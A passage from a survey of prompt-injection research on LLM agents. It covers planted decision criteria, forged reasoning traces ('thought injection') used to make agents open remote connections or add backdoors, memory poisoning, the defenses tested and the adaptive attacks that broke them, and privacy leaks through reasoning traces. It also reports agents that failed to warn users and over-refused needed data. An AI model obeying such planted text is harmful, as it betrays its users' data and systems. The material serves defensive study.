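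3. The model's final label differs from the one it gives without the attack.

One attack exploits the fact that models often set out criteria before they make a decision. A helper model first collects typical reasons for calling an email spam. It then picks out reasons that don't apply to the attacker's email, since even obvious spam lacks some typical features. Finally, it writes a passage in which it presents those reasons as the official criteria for spam, checks the email against them and concludes that the email isn't spam. The attacker adds this passage to the email.

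Liu and colleagues tested five open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters on detecting spam emails, toxic comments and negative film reviews. They defined the attack success rate as the share of originally correct decisions that the attack reversed. For comparison, they also ran six goal-hijacking attacks.

Defensive instructions added to the prompt to keep the model on its task barely changed how often planted criteria reversed its decisions. In Gemma-3-27B's decisions about toxic comments, planted criteria reversed 93.7% without such an instruction and 94.2% with it. The same instruction reduced the reversals caused by one goal-hijacking attack from 98.7% to 4.7%.

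They also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that train the model itself not to obey instructions in data. The table compares planted criteria with the most effective goal-hijacking attack in each setting.

| Task | StruQ: planted criteria | StruQ: best goal hijacking | SecAlign: planted criteria | SecAlign: best goal hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
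| Negative reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

Planted criteria clearly did better against StruQ. The results against SecAlign are mixed, and a long goal-hijacking attack that gradually changes the subject did much better than they did on spam. SecAlign kept the success of planted criteria fairly low on two of the three tasks, so training against injected instructions seems to give some protection against false criteria too.

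To check that the models were still doing the user's task, Liu and colleagues added small extra instructions, such as a required output format. Under the planted criteria, Gemma-3-27B followed these extra instructions 98% of the time in three of four tests and 76% of the time in the fourth, where the rate without an attack was 69%. Under goal hijacking, it never followed them more than 49% of the time. A defense that only checks whether the agent is still on task would therefore miss the planted criteria.

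The second condition is loose, because the planted passage argues for a label and states it as the conclusion, even though it doesn't command one. A model could therefore simply copy the answer. When Liu and colleagues left out the worked reasoning and planted only the criteria, the attack's success rate on the smallest model fell from 73–94% to 33–67%, depending on the task and the prompt defense. False criteria alone were thus enough to reverse many of that model's decisions, but adding the worked reasoning reversed considerably more.

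A measure of how much attention the model paid to the original instruction still separated attacked inputs from clean ones. The experiments covered only single classifications by fairly small models, so they don't show how often planted criteria would mislead a large model during a long task that involves tools.

### Why judgment is harder to protect than instruction following

CaMeL can stop outside text from changing an agent's plan. As Qu and colleagues point out, this works because tool choices and tool inputs are structured objects, which a program can keep separate from untrusted data or track as they move. When an agent reviews a paper, its judgment can't be separated from the untrusted text in this way, because that text is the evidence it needs for the review.

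Removing only the manipulative sentences sounds more promising, but identifying them requires judging untrusted text, and an attacker may be able to distort that judgment too.

Defenders also can't check the equation directly once an agent is in use. Researchers in a laboratory can compare the scores of the original and altered papers, but a conference receives only the altered one. A runtime monitor wouldn't help much, because a score of 7 is as valid an output as a score of 5.

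Qu and colleagues assessed 11 defense systems and found none that guarantees judgment integrity. Five protect it partially, mainly by detecting or removing suspicious text, and the other six don't address it. The six include CaMeL, which Qu and colleagues credit with fully enforcing both instruction integrity and data flow integrity.

### Planted text mistaken for the agent's own thinking

A reasoning trace is part of the text that a model continues, so it strongly influences what the model does next. An attacker can plant text that imitates a completed trace ending in a decision to act.

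In Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion, a model identifies its own reasoning by its style and can't distinguish it from a good imitation, so forged reasoning should manipulate the model. They tested this by placing forged reasoning in user prompts and tool results. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, while the same attempts without the forged reasoning almost never worked.

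In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested the idea, which they call thought injection, on agents with tools. They built a cyber range, an isolated network for security experiments, with an agent's machine, a server controlled by the attacker and a code repository. The agent's job was to summarize a business document that contained the planted text. The attacker wanted the agent either to open a remote connection that would let the server read secrets, or to add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a software project and upload the result.

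The planted text had three versions. One was an ordinary set of instructions, presented as a security exercise. The other two were reasoning traces that the two tested models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, wrote when the researchers openly asked them to do the same tasks. The researchers tested each version with and without the special markers that normally enclose a model's reasoning. The table gives the attack success rates for the remote connection first and the backdoor second, each based on 50 runs.

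| Voice of the planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, markers | MiniMax-M2.5, no markers | GLM-5.2, markers | GLM-5.2, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The ordinary injections failed in all 400 runs, while injections with the same goals written in MiniMax's own voice succeeded in up to half. A developer who had tested MiniMax only with ordinary injections would have concluded that it was safe.

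The results only partly support Ye and colleagues' claim that style is what matters. Markers made the attack about five times as effective on MiniMax, even though they were just more text inside a document. In a separate test without tools, Illendula and colleagues put short invented thoughts into user messages to make three models reveal customer records. Markers raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Removing markers from incoming text would help with some models but wouldn't stop the attack. In about a fifth of the successful runs, the private data appeared only in the model's reasoning trace.

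Voice may not explain the whole difference, because a trace in MiniMax's voice also contains MiniMax's own plan for the task, which may be easier for it to follow than someone else's instructions. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that vary the voice and the plan separately.

The agents also usually didn't warn their users. When MiniMax read its own reasoning with the markers, its final answer didn't mention the planted text in 71% of the remote-connection runs and 68% of the backdoor runs. When GLM-5.2 read its own reasoning with markers, it never mentioned the text in the remote-connection runs, although the attack succeeded in only 16% of them. Most of those users would have come to no harm, but they wouldn't have learned that the document was hostile.

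### Planted memories

A planted memory can do harm repeatedly. If Alice's assistant saves a stranger's false claim that she wants copies of her invoices sent to a certain address, the assistant could leak every invoice from then on.

Planted text affects a later task only if the agent saves it, retrieves it during that task and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through these stages in five memory systems. It joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences, in which each task was a new session but the memory carried over. The attacker added text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and did nothing more. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

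The table shows the share of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. Another model produced the improved text by repeatedly rewriting the attack to suit the memory system. The last column comes from longer sequences with more varied tasks. These sequences began after the memory had taken in about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | What it stores | Original text | Improved text | Memory already in use |
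|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Saving the text did not ensure that the agent would later retrieve it or act on it. Graphiti saved the original version in 98% of sequences but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions, because its searches return short facts rather than full episodes. When a system retrieved the text, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time. The improved version raised this share to 64% in Letta.

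The attack was weaker when the memory already held harmless conversations, because the planted text had to compete with more material. With Memora, the agent then carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.3% of later sessions, but 45.2% of the sequences included at least one such session, which would matter more to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Planted text can also spread, because when the agent acts on it, the memory system may save a record of what the agent did, which can contain the attacker's instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. Deleting the original entry might therefore leave the attack in place.

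*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the precaution of checking each entry before the agent saves it, using ten models and 1,227 cases. Some attacks used one plainly harmful entry. Others split the harmful claim across several innocent-looking entries, or used an entry that mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report. Without a defense, the planted entries produced the attacker's intended answer in 62.6% of cases overall.

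Checking each entry for consistency with existing memories reduced the success rate of single harmful entries from 45.4% to 4.8%. Split attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time, down from 51.7%, and dormant attacks 27.8% of the time, down from 76.7%. The check can miss split attacks because it examines one entry at a time, while the harm comes from the combination of entries. Adding checks at retrieval and a filter for unusual entries reduced the overall success rate to 10.7%. The attacks were static, so these success rates are best read as minimums.

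*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving a lot to memory and retrieving it readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Agents could save and retrieve less, but they would lose some of the benefit of memory.

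## Training and prompting the model to resist manipulation

A developer can try to make the model itself harder to manipulate. The easiest way is to change the prompt to help the model tell the user's request from text written by others. A developer who controls the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also train it to ignore injected instructions. Another option is to add a detector that screens text before the model reads it. All of these defenses rely on learned judgments, and their measured success rates depend heavily on how hard testers tried to break them.

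### Marking outside text and repeating the request

Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks outside text before the model processes it. The program might put special markers around an email or alter the email's text throughout to show its origin, and the prompt explains what the marking means. Prompt sandwiching, also from 2024, repeats the user's request after the outside text, as does a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues tried on AgentDojo.

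Both methods add little overhead and work on models that the developer can't retrain. Microsoft uses spotlighting in its products, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But the explanation of the marking is only text, and the attacker's text competes with it for influence over the model. Sandwiching does little against an injection that presents the attacker's task as a necessary step toward Alice's. Reminding the model of her request may even give it more reason to take that step.

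### Training the model to prefer the user's instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions, with the developer's system prompt above the user and tool results lowest. Training on examples where these sources conflict teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's IH-Challenge dataset, from 2026, provides such examples.

StruQ (2024) uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data, then trains the model on examples in which the correct answer ignores instructions in the data. Its successor SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, describe how it builds them. For each prompt x that contains an injection, the chosen answer y_w does the user's task and the rejected answer y_l does the attacker's. Training then minimizes the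 average of this loss, known as direct preference optimization:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it.
- β sets how strongly the training counts changes from the original model.
- σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

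Suppose x combines a stranger's email with Alice's request for a summary. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the summary twice as likely as before and the obedient answer a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to log 20, or about 3. With β = 0.1, as in SecAlign, the loss falls to about 0.55.

The loss covers only the injections in the training set. He, Wang and colleagues point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) that StruQ and SecAlign build those injections from a fixed set of templates. The loss does not ensure that the model will also ignore an injection written quite differently.

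### Screening text before the model reads it

Most detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary text and known injections. PromptArmor (2025) instead prompts a language model to check whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to quote it. A program then deletes the quoted words from the text.

Shah and colleagues tried PromptArmor with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both the guard and the agent's model. The guard flagged only 21% to 32% of attacks on three benchmarks. It also tended to paraphrase the injection instead of quoting it, so the program found a match in fewer than 1% of flagged cases and passed the rest on unchanged. Even if every flagged attack counted as blocked, 31% to 52% of attacks would have succeeded, compared with 46% to 72% without a defense. PromptArmor's developers report better results with more powerful models, so these figures mainly show that a small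 model makes a poor guard.

Two other detectors rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from instructions in the tool results.

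### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported attacks on twelve defenses, most of which had originally claimed attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Their attacks all run the same loop: propose some injections, score them against the defended model, select the best and use them to improve the next round. There were four ways of running it:

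- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, with successful injections as the reward.
- Search keeps a pool of injections and has a language model rewrite the most promising ones.
- People write the injections themselves. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

The table shows the highest success rate Nasr and colleagues report for an automated attack on each defense. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants harmful material from the model.

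| Defense | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Over 95% (search) |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds an optimized defensive prompt | 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
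| MetaSecAlign, a later SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Over 90% each (search) |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 95% (search) |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. But human attackers still got past the defenses, making 265 successful injections against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The successes against sandwiching justified Debenedetti and colleagues' doubt about repeating the user's request. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the search method attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

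Many successful injections didn't look like attacks. One that got past a detector read like an office rule about record-keeping. A detector strict enough to catch it would also flag a lot of genuine office mail.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because each test followed the defense's original evaluation. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, while MetaSecAlign was tested against attacks on an agent with tools. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger writing to Alice would lack, such as unlimited computing power and, against the detectors, a confidence score for every attempt. Keeping the defense secret would not have helped MELON much, though, because the search succeeded 76% of the time before the attacker knew anything about the defense.

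### Training the model's internal state

Shah and colleagues' method, Activation Consistency Training (May 2026), works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The idea is that a prompt with an injection should leave the model in the same state as the same prompt without one. The training pairs each clean prompt with a "wrapped" version that contains an injection, and minimizes:

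L = average over pairs of Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h(p_wrapped)[ℓ, t] − h₀(p_clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model, ℓ is a layer and t is a token position. The sum covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, usually about six. These mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply, so the method acts just before the model begins to reason. It doesn't need example answers or reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens.

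Shah and colleagues compared this with training the model to reproduce the answer it gives to the clean prompt. They then trained a new attacker against each defended model and gave it eight tries per case. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one try succeeded.

| Model | No defense | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
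| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

Training on activations did better than training on answers on four of the five models, but even the best result left more than a third of cases open to attack. Static tests would have been misleading here too. On one static benchmark, 29.6% of attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after training on activations and only 4.4% after training on answers, the reverse of the order under adaptive attack. Gaining robustness also lowered the same model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 83.1% to 74.9%.

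Shah and colleagues also gave their jailbreak-trained models forged reasoning that ended in a decision to comply. The models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on answers lost much of their resistance. This suggests that a defense can survive corrupted reasoning if it takes effect earlier. But the experiment used harmful requests from users, and the injection tests involved no tools, so it remains unknown whether the method would protect an agent from thought injection.

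### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed. Classifiers stayed robust only when they were trained against an attacker that kept adapting to them, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

AI companies have adopted versions of this approach. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company evaluates Gemini's robustness to injections. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company's researchers as saying that they fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections so that it would ignore them and follow the user's request. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacking model it developed through self-play.

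An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it. When He and colleagues added such an attacker's injections to a small model's training data, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their method, reasoning-enabled task alignment (RETA, June 2026), also rewards the attacker for variety. A language model summarizes each injection's strategy and scores from 1 to 5 how well a list of known strategies explains it. The reward for variety is 1 − (score − 1)/4, so an entirely familiar strategy earns 0 and an entirely new one earns 1.

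The defending model then trains on the successful injections. It earns rewards for completing the user's task, for not completing the attacker's, and for reasoning that passes two checks before each action:

- The reasoning identifies anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect the agent.
- The planned tool calls follow from the user's request alone and don't depend on instructions in outside text.

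Adding the reasoning seems to help. In a simpler version of the training, it cut the success rate of unfamiliar static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and of one adaptive search attack from 40.0% to 27.5%.

With the full RETA method, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 3.75% against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.5% and 5.0% for MetaSecAlign. Each average covers 240 runs (six attacks on 40 cases), so the difference on Llama is only 9 successes versus 12. The attacks also seem to have been fairly weak. They succeeded only 32.1% of the time against undefended Qwen and 14.2% against undefended Llama, even though He and colleagues had picked cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable. Stronger attacks would probably succeed more often against RETA too.

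In several of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. In others, it refused to use information the task needed because it came from outside. The second check encourages these refusals. If Alice asks her assistant to carry out a cleanup list, deleting file 13 doesn't follow from her request alone, so a model that applied the check strictly would refuse to do it.

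The checks also wouldn't catch a biased ranking, because every tool call would still follow from the user's request.

### A swarm of attacking agents

By 2026, the attacks that had broken the twelve defenses no longer worked well on the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested whether prompt injection had been solved or the attacks had become too weak.

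The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios, each with tools from two unrelated fields. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record some health measurements. The team made most of the attacker's goals harmless because it wanted to measure only whether the model accepted the attacker's instruction. A model that accepted a harmful instruction might still refuse to carry it out because it recognized the harm.

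The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can try 20 injections, for a total of 320. The agents see each attempt's score, share notes, and can look up the best injections other agents have found. An attack succeeds only if the target calls the right tool with almost exactly the right inputs.

This table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study, ran the swarm.

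| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength made a large difference. Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when any of the three Flash models ran the swarm, but in only 87 when Argon ran it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance rate fell from 73% to 34% when the attacker changed from 3.8 Flash to Argon. A model that looks fully robust today could therefore look weaker against a more capable attacker in the future.

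Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. The injections that defeated sandwiching a year earlier used a similar approach. Training a model to resist it is hard because many legitimate tasks require a step the user never mentioned.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defenses outside the model, so the figures don't describe a finished product. In a smaller test with those defenses on, a swarm run by GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. Attacks with harmless goals, like those tested, may also be easier than theft. But the researchers note that an attacker could chain several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

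### What system cards report

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 card, which uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks the model resisted (99.79% for indirect injections), which is converted to an attack success rate in the table. The Gemini row comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who cite Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

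| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red tests | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Recent Gemini models | Attacks reused from Gray Swan's public contest | Reused, not adapted | Under 1% |

Opus 5 and Astra both have attack success rates of about 0.2% per attempt, but those rates come from different attacks, so they don't establish that the models are equally robust. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, show how much the choice of attacks matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks on Sol succeeded in OpenAI's own tests. If attempts were independent, that would mean a 44% chance of at least one success in 15, but the measured figure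 on the Gray Swan benchmark was 20.0%. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so Astra may do better against GPT-Red than against an unfamiliar attacker.

Prompt injections can succeed far more often when an attacker gets many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

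Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing and which safeguards are on. According to figures VentureBeat took from Claude Opus 4.6's February 2026 system card, all 200 attempts to attack a restricted coding agent failed, even without added safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

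Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal. The result is an improvement, but Kurakin and colleagues also found no successful attacks on Argon until they tested it against a stronger attacker.

### Can a model's resistance serve as a security boundary?

A security boundary is a control that people rely on when they decide what to put behind it. A bank can let strangers use its website because the site's code won't show them other customers' accounts, whatever they type. The argument that a model's resistance can't play this role runs as follows:

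1. A boundary has to hold against the inputs an attacker chooses, including the worst ones.
2. A model's resistance is a tendency it has learned from examples. Nothing in its design rules out an input that overcomes it.
3. Attackers can search for such inputs, and the search improves as AI models do.
4. Tests can find failures but can't show that none remain.
5. For some agents, one failure is enough to cause serious harm.
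6. So nobody should give an agent access that would be intolerable if misused merely because its model resists injections well.

Premise 2 follows from how language models work, and Nasr and colleagues themselves make the point in premise 4. Premise 5 is true of an agent that can move a company's money, but perhaps not of one that recommends recipes.

The main dispute is about premise 3. The swarm saw a score after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails Alice usually sees no result. But if her assistant uses a commercial model, the stranger can buy access to the same model and practice on it first. How well the practiced injection works then depends on how closely the stranger's copy matches Alice's assistant, including its system prompt, tools and any filters. Injections carried over from other models and settings have recently done badly, as the Gemini figures show. An attack on Alice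 is therefore harder than the swarm's results suggest, but still possible.

Defenders of model training can accept the conclusion and still say that resistance is worth paying for, because attackers have limited budgets. Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and finding a working injection costs F. The expected profit from n attempts is:

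n(pV − c) − F

Better resistance lowers p and raises F. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the single-attempt success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, raising the average number of attempts per success from 200 to 500. Each extra failure also gives someone another chance to notice the attack. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers.

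How much this protects anyone depends on the other quantities. If a success is worth $100 and an email costs one cent, each email at a 0.2% success rate earns 20 cents on average, so the attack is profitable once the attacker has recovered F. The success rate would have to fall below 0.01% to make the attack unprofitable. If each attempt costs a dollar, perhaps because failed attempts get the attacker's accounts closed, the attack already loses money at 0.2%. F gives less protection than it seems to when millions of people use the same model, because the attacker can spread the cost of one good injection over all of them.

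Training the model therefore reduces how often attacks succeed, but it doesn't limit the damage a successful attack does. It may be enough for an agent with little power. Kurakin and colleagues, whose employer has one of the most resistant models, conclude that developers should probably not rely on hardening the model alone.

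## How private information leaks through reasoning

An agent can ignore every injected instruction and still leak private information. Alice's assistant may mention her account number or reset code even if no one attacks it, because they were in its context.

### Contextual integrity

Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on who receives the information and why. Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Contextual integrity means that information flows only as its setting permits. The setting includes people's social roles, the purpose of the exchange and the norms that govern it (*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, 2026). For example, an assistant may share a medication history with a healthcare provider but not with a travel website (Green, Gubri and colleagues, *Leaky Thoughts*, 2025).

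An assistant has to consider the fact, the recipient and the purpose together when deciding what to share. Alice's assistant may give her account number to her accountant for a tax return, but not to a restaurant where it is booking a table. A rule against ever revealing the number would block the tax return. A list of trusted recipients could let the assistant tell the accountant about her medical appointments, which the accountant has no reason to know about.

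Private information can leave Alice's assistant by at least five routes:

| Route | Example | Who may learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A reply to the restaurant mentions her medical appointment | The restaurant |
| Reasoning trace | The assistant writes out her account number while deciding not to share it | Anyone who can read the trace or its logs |
| Tool-call inputs | A web search includes her account number | The search company |
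| Memory | A letter to her landlord includes a health problem from an earlier session | The landlord |
| Inference | The assistant works out from several sources that she is looking for a new job, and says so in a report | Her manager |

### Longer reasoning, leakier traces

Green and colleagues tested 13 open models as personal assistants. They invented 20 people with 26 facts each, such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. Each of the 4,160 prompts contained one person's profile and asked whether the model should share one fact in one situation. Each prompt also told the model to use placeholders for private facts in its reasoning trace.

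The eight reasoning models rarely followed this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in about 5% of its traces. The others used them in roughly 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one private fact.

Green and colleagues then made three of the models reason for longer. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends the trace too early, a program replaced it with a word such as "Wait". When the trace length increased from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces that used private data rose by 12.35 points.

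Two of the models also shared 7.8 and 3.5 points fewer of the facts they should have shared, so the more cautious answers don't seem to reflect better judgment. Green and colleagues suggest that the models kept reconsidering and became reluctant to share anything. The inserted words express doubt, so they may have caused some of this caution. A model that chooses to reason for longer might behave differently.

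Reasoning traces also don't always stay hidden. On average, the models accidentally included some of their reasoning in 5.55% of their answers. In another test, the prompt ended with an instruction for the model to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private fact that a similar attack on the system prompt had not.

The researchers also examined 200 leaks by hand. In about three quarters of the leaks in traces, the model simply recalled a private fact, such as writing down someone's age when asked about it. Leaks in answers had more varied causes, the most common being a misunderstanding of what the situation allowed (39.8%). Reasoning that spilled into the answer caused only 9.4% of them, so cleaning up traces would leave most answer leaks in place. When Green and colleagues replaced private facts in the trace before the model wrote its answer, privacy improved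 by 3.13 points and utility fell by 8.13 points.

### Other people's records

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models protect records about people other than the user. It mainly tested Apertus, an open Swiss model of the kind that interests hospitals and public offices. The system prompt contained three invented records, one of them the logged-in user's, and prohibited the model from giving that user anyone else's data. The user then made short requests, such as for another person's diagnosis or a translation of that person's record.

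The table shows how often protected data appeared in the 630 replies per model, excluding replies whose reasoning hit the length limit. The last column comes from a separate run in which the prompt also included an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning.

| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Only in the trace, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 5% |
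| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | Not comparable |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 17% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

A tester who read only the answers would have rated Olmo 3.1 32B as highly as the Gemma models, although half of its replies exposed a record. Apertus 8B had a low trace-only figure, but it usually leaked the data in its answer. The extra instruction significantly changed the rate of trace-only leaks in only one model, Olmo 3 7B, where it increased.

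Some models also copied records into their traces for no apparent reason. When the user asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B reproduced other people's data in 32% of replies.

A trace can also preserve data that a program has deleted elsewhere, and some systems feed earlier reasoning back to the model on the next turn. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by deleting another person's record after the first turn, so that it remained only in the trace, and then having the user ask what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other models almost never repeated any of it.

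### Private facts that nobody wrote down

An answer can reveal a private fact without quoting it. Gemma 4 31B never revealed a record when the user supplied a false value and asked for a correction. But when the user asked whether the other person was the older of the two, 96% of its yes-or-no answers were right.

Reasoning made some models better at this kind of disclosure. Otroshi Shahreza asked for facts that a model had to work out, such as the age difference between two people. Each question came with two versions of the record that had different correct answers, so a model that guessed would seldom get both right. Apertus 8B got both right in 26% of pairs without reasoning and 91% with it.

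Even a refusal can be informative. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. Suppose a user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague has such a diagnosis. After a refusal, the chance is:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 25%

To avoid this, the model would have to refuse equally often whatever the record contained.

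An agent with several tools can also combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report for its user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a question about non-compete agreements. The assistant infers that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report.

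Their benchmark has 1,000 invented cases that meet three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive, and the task doesn't require it.
2. No single tool result supports it.
3. Two or more results together do.

The model sees a request and descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, and answers from their stored results. Six models without reasoning completed 98.0% of tasks but revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five.

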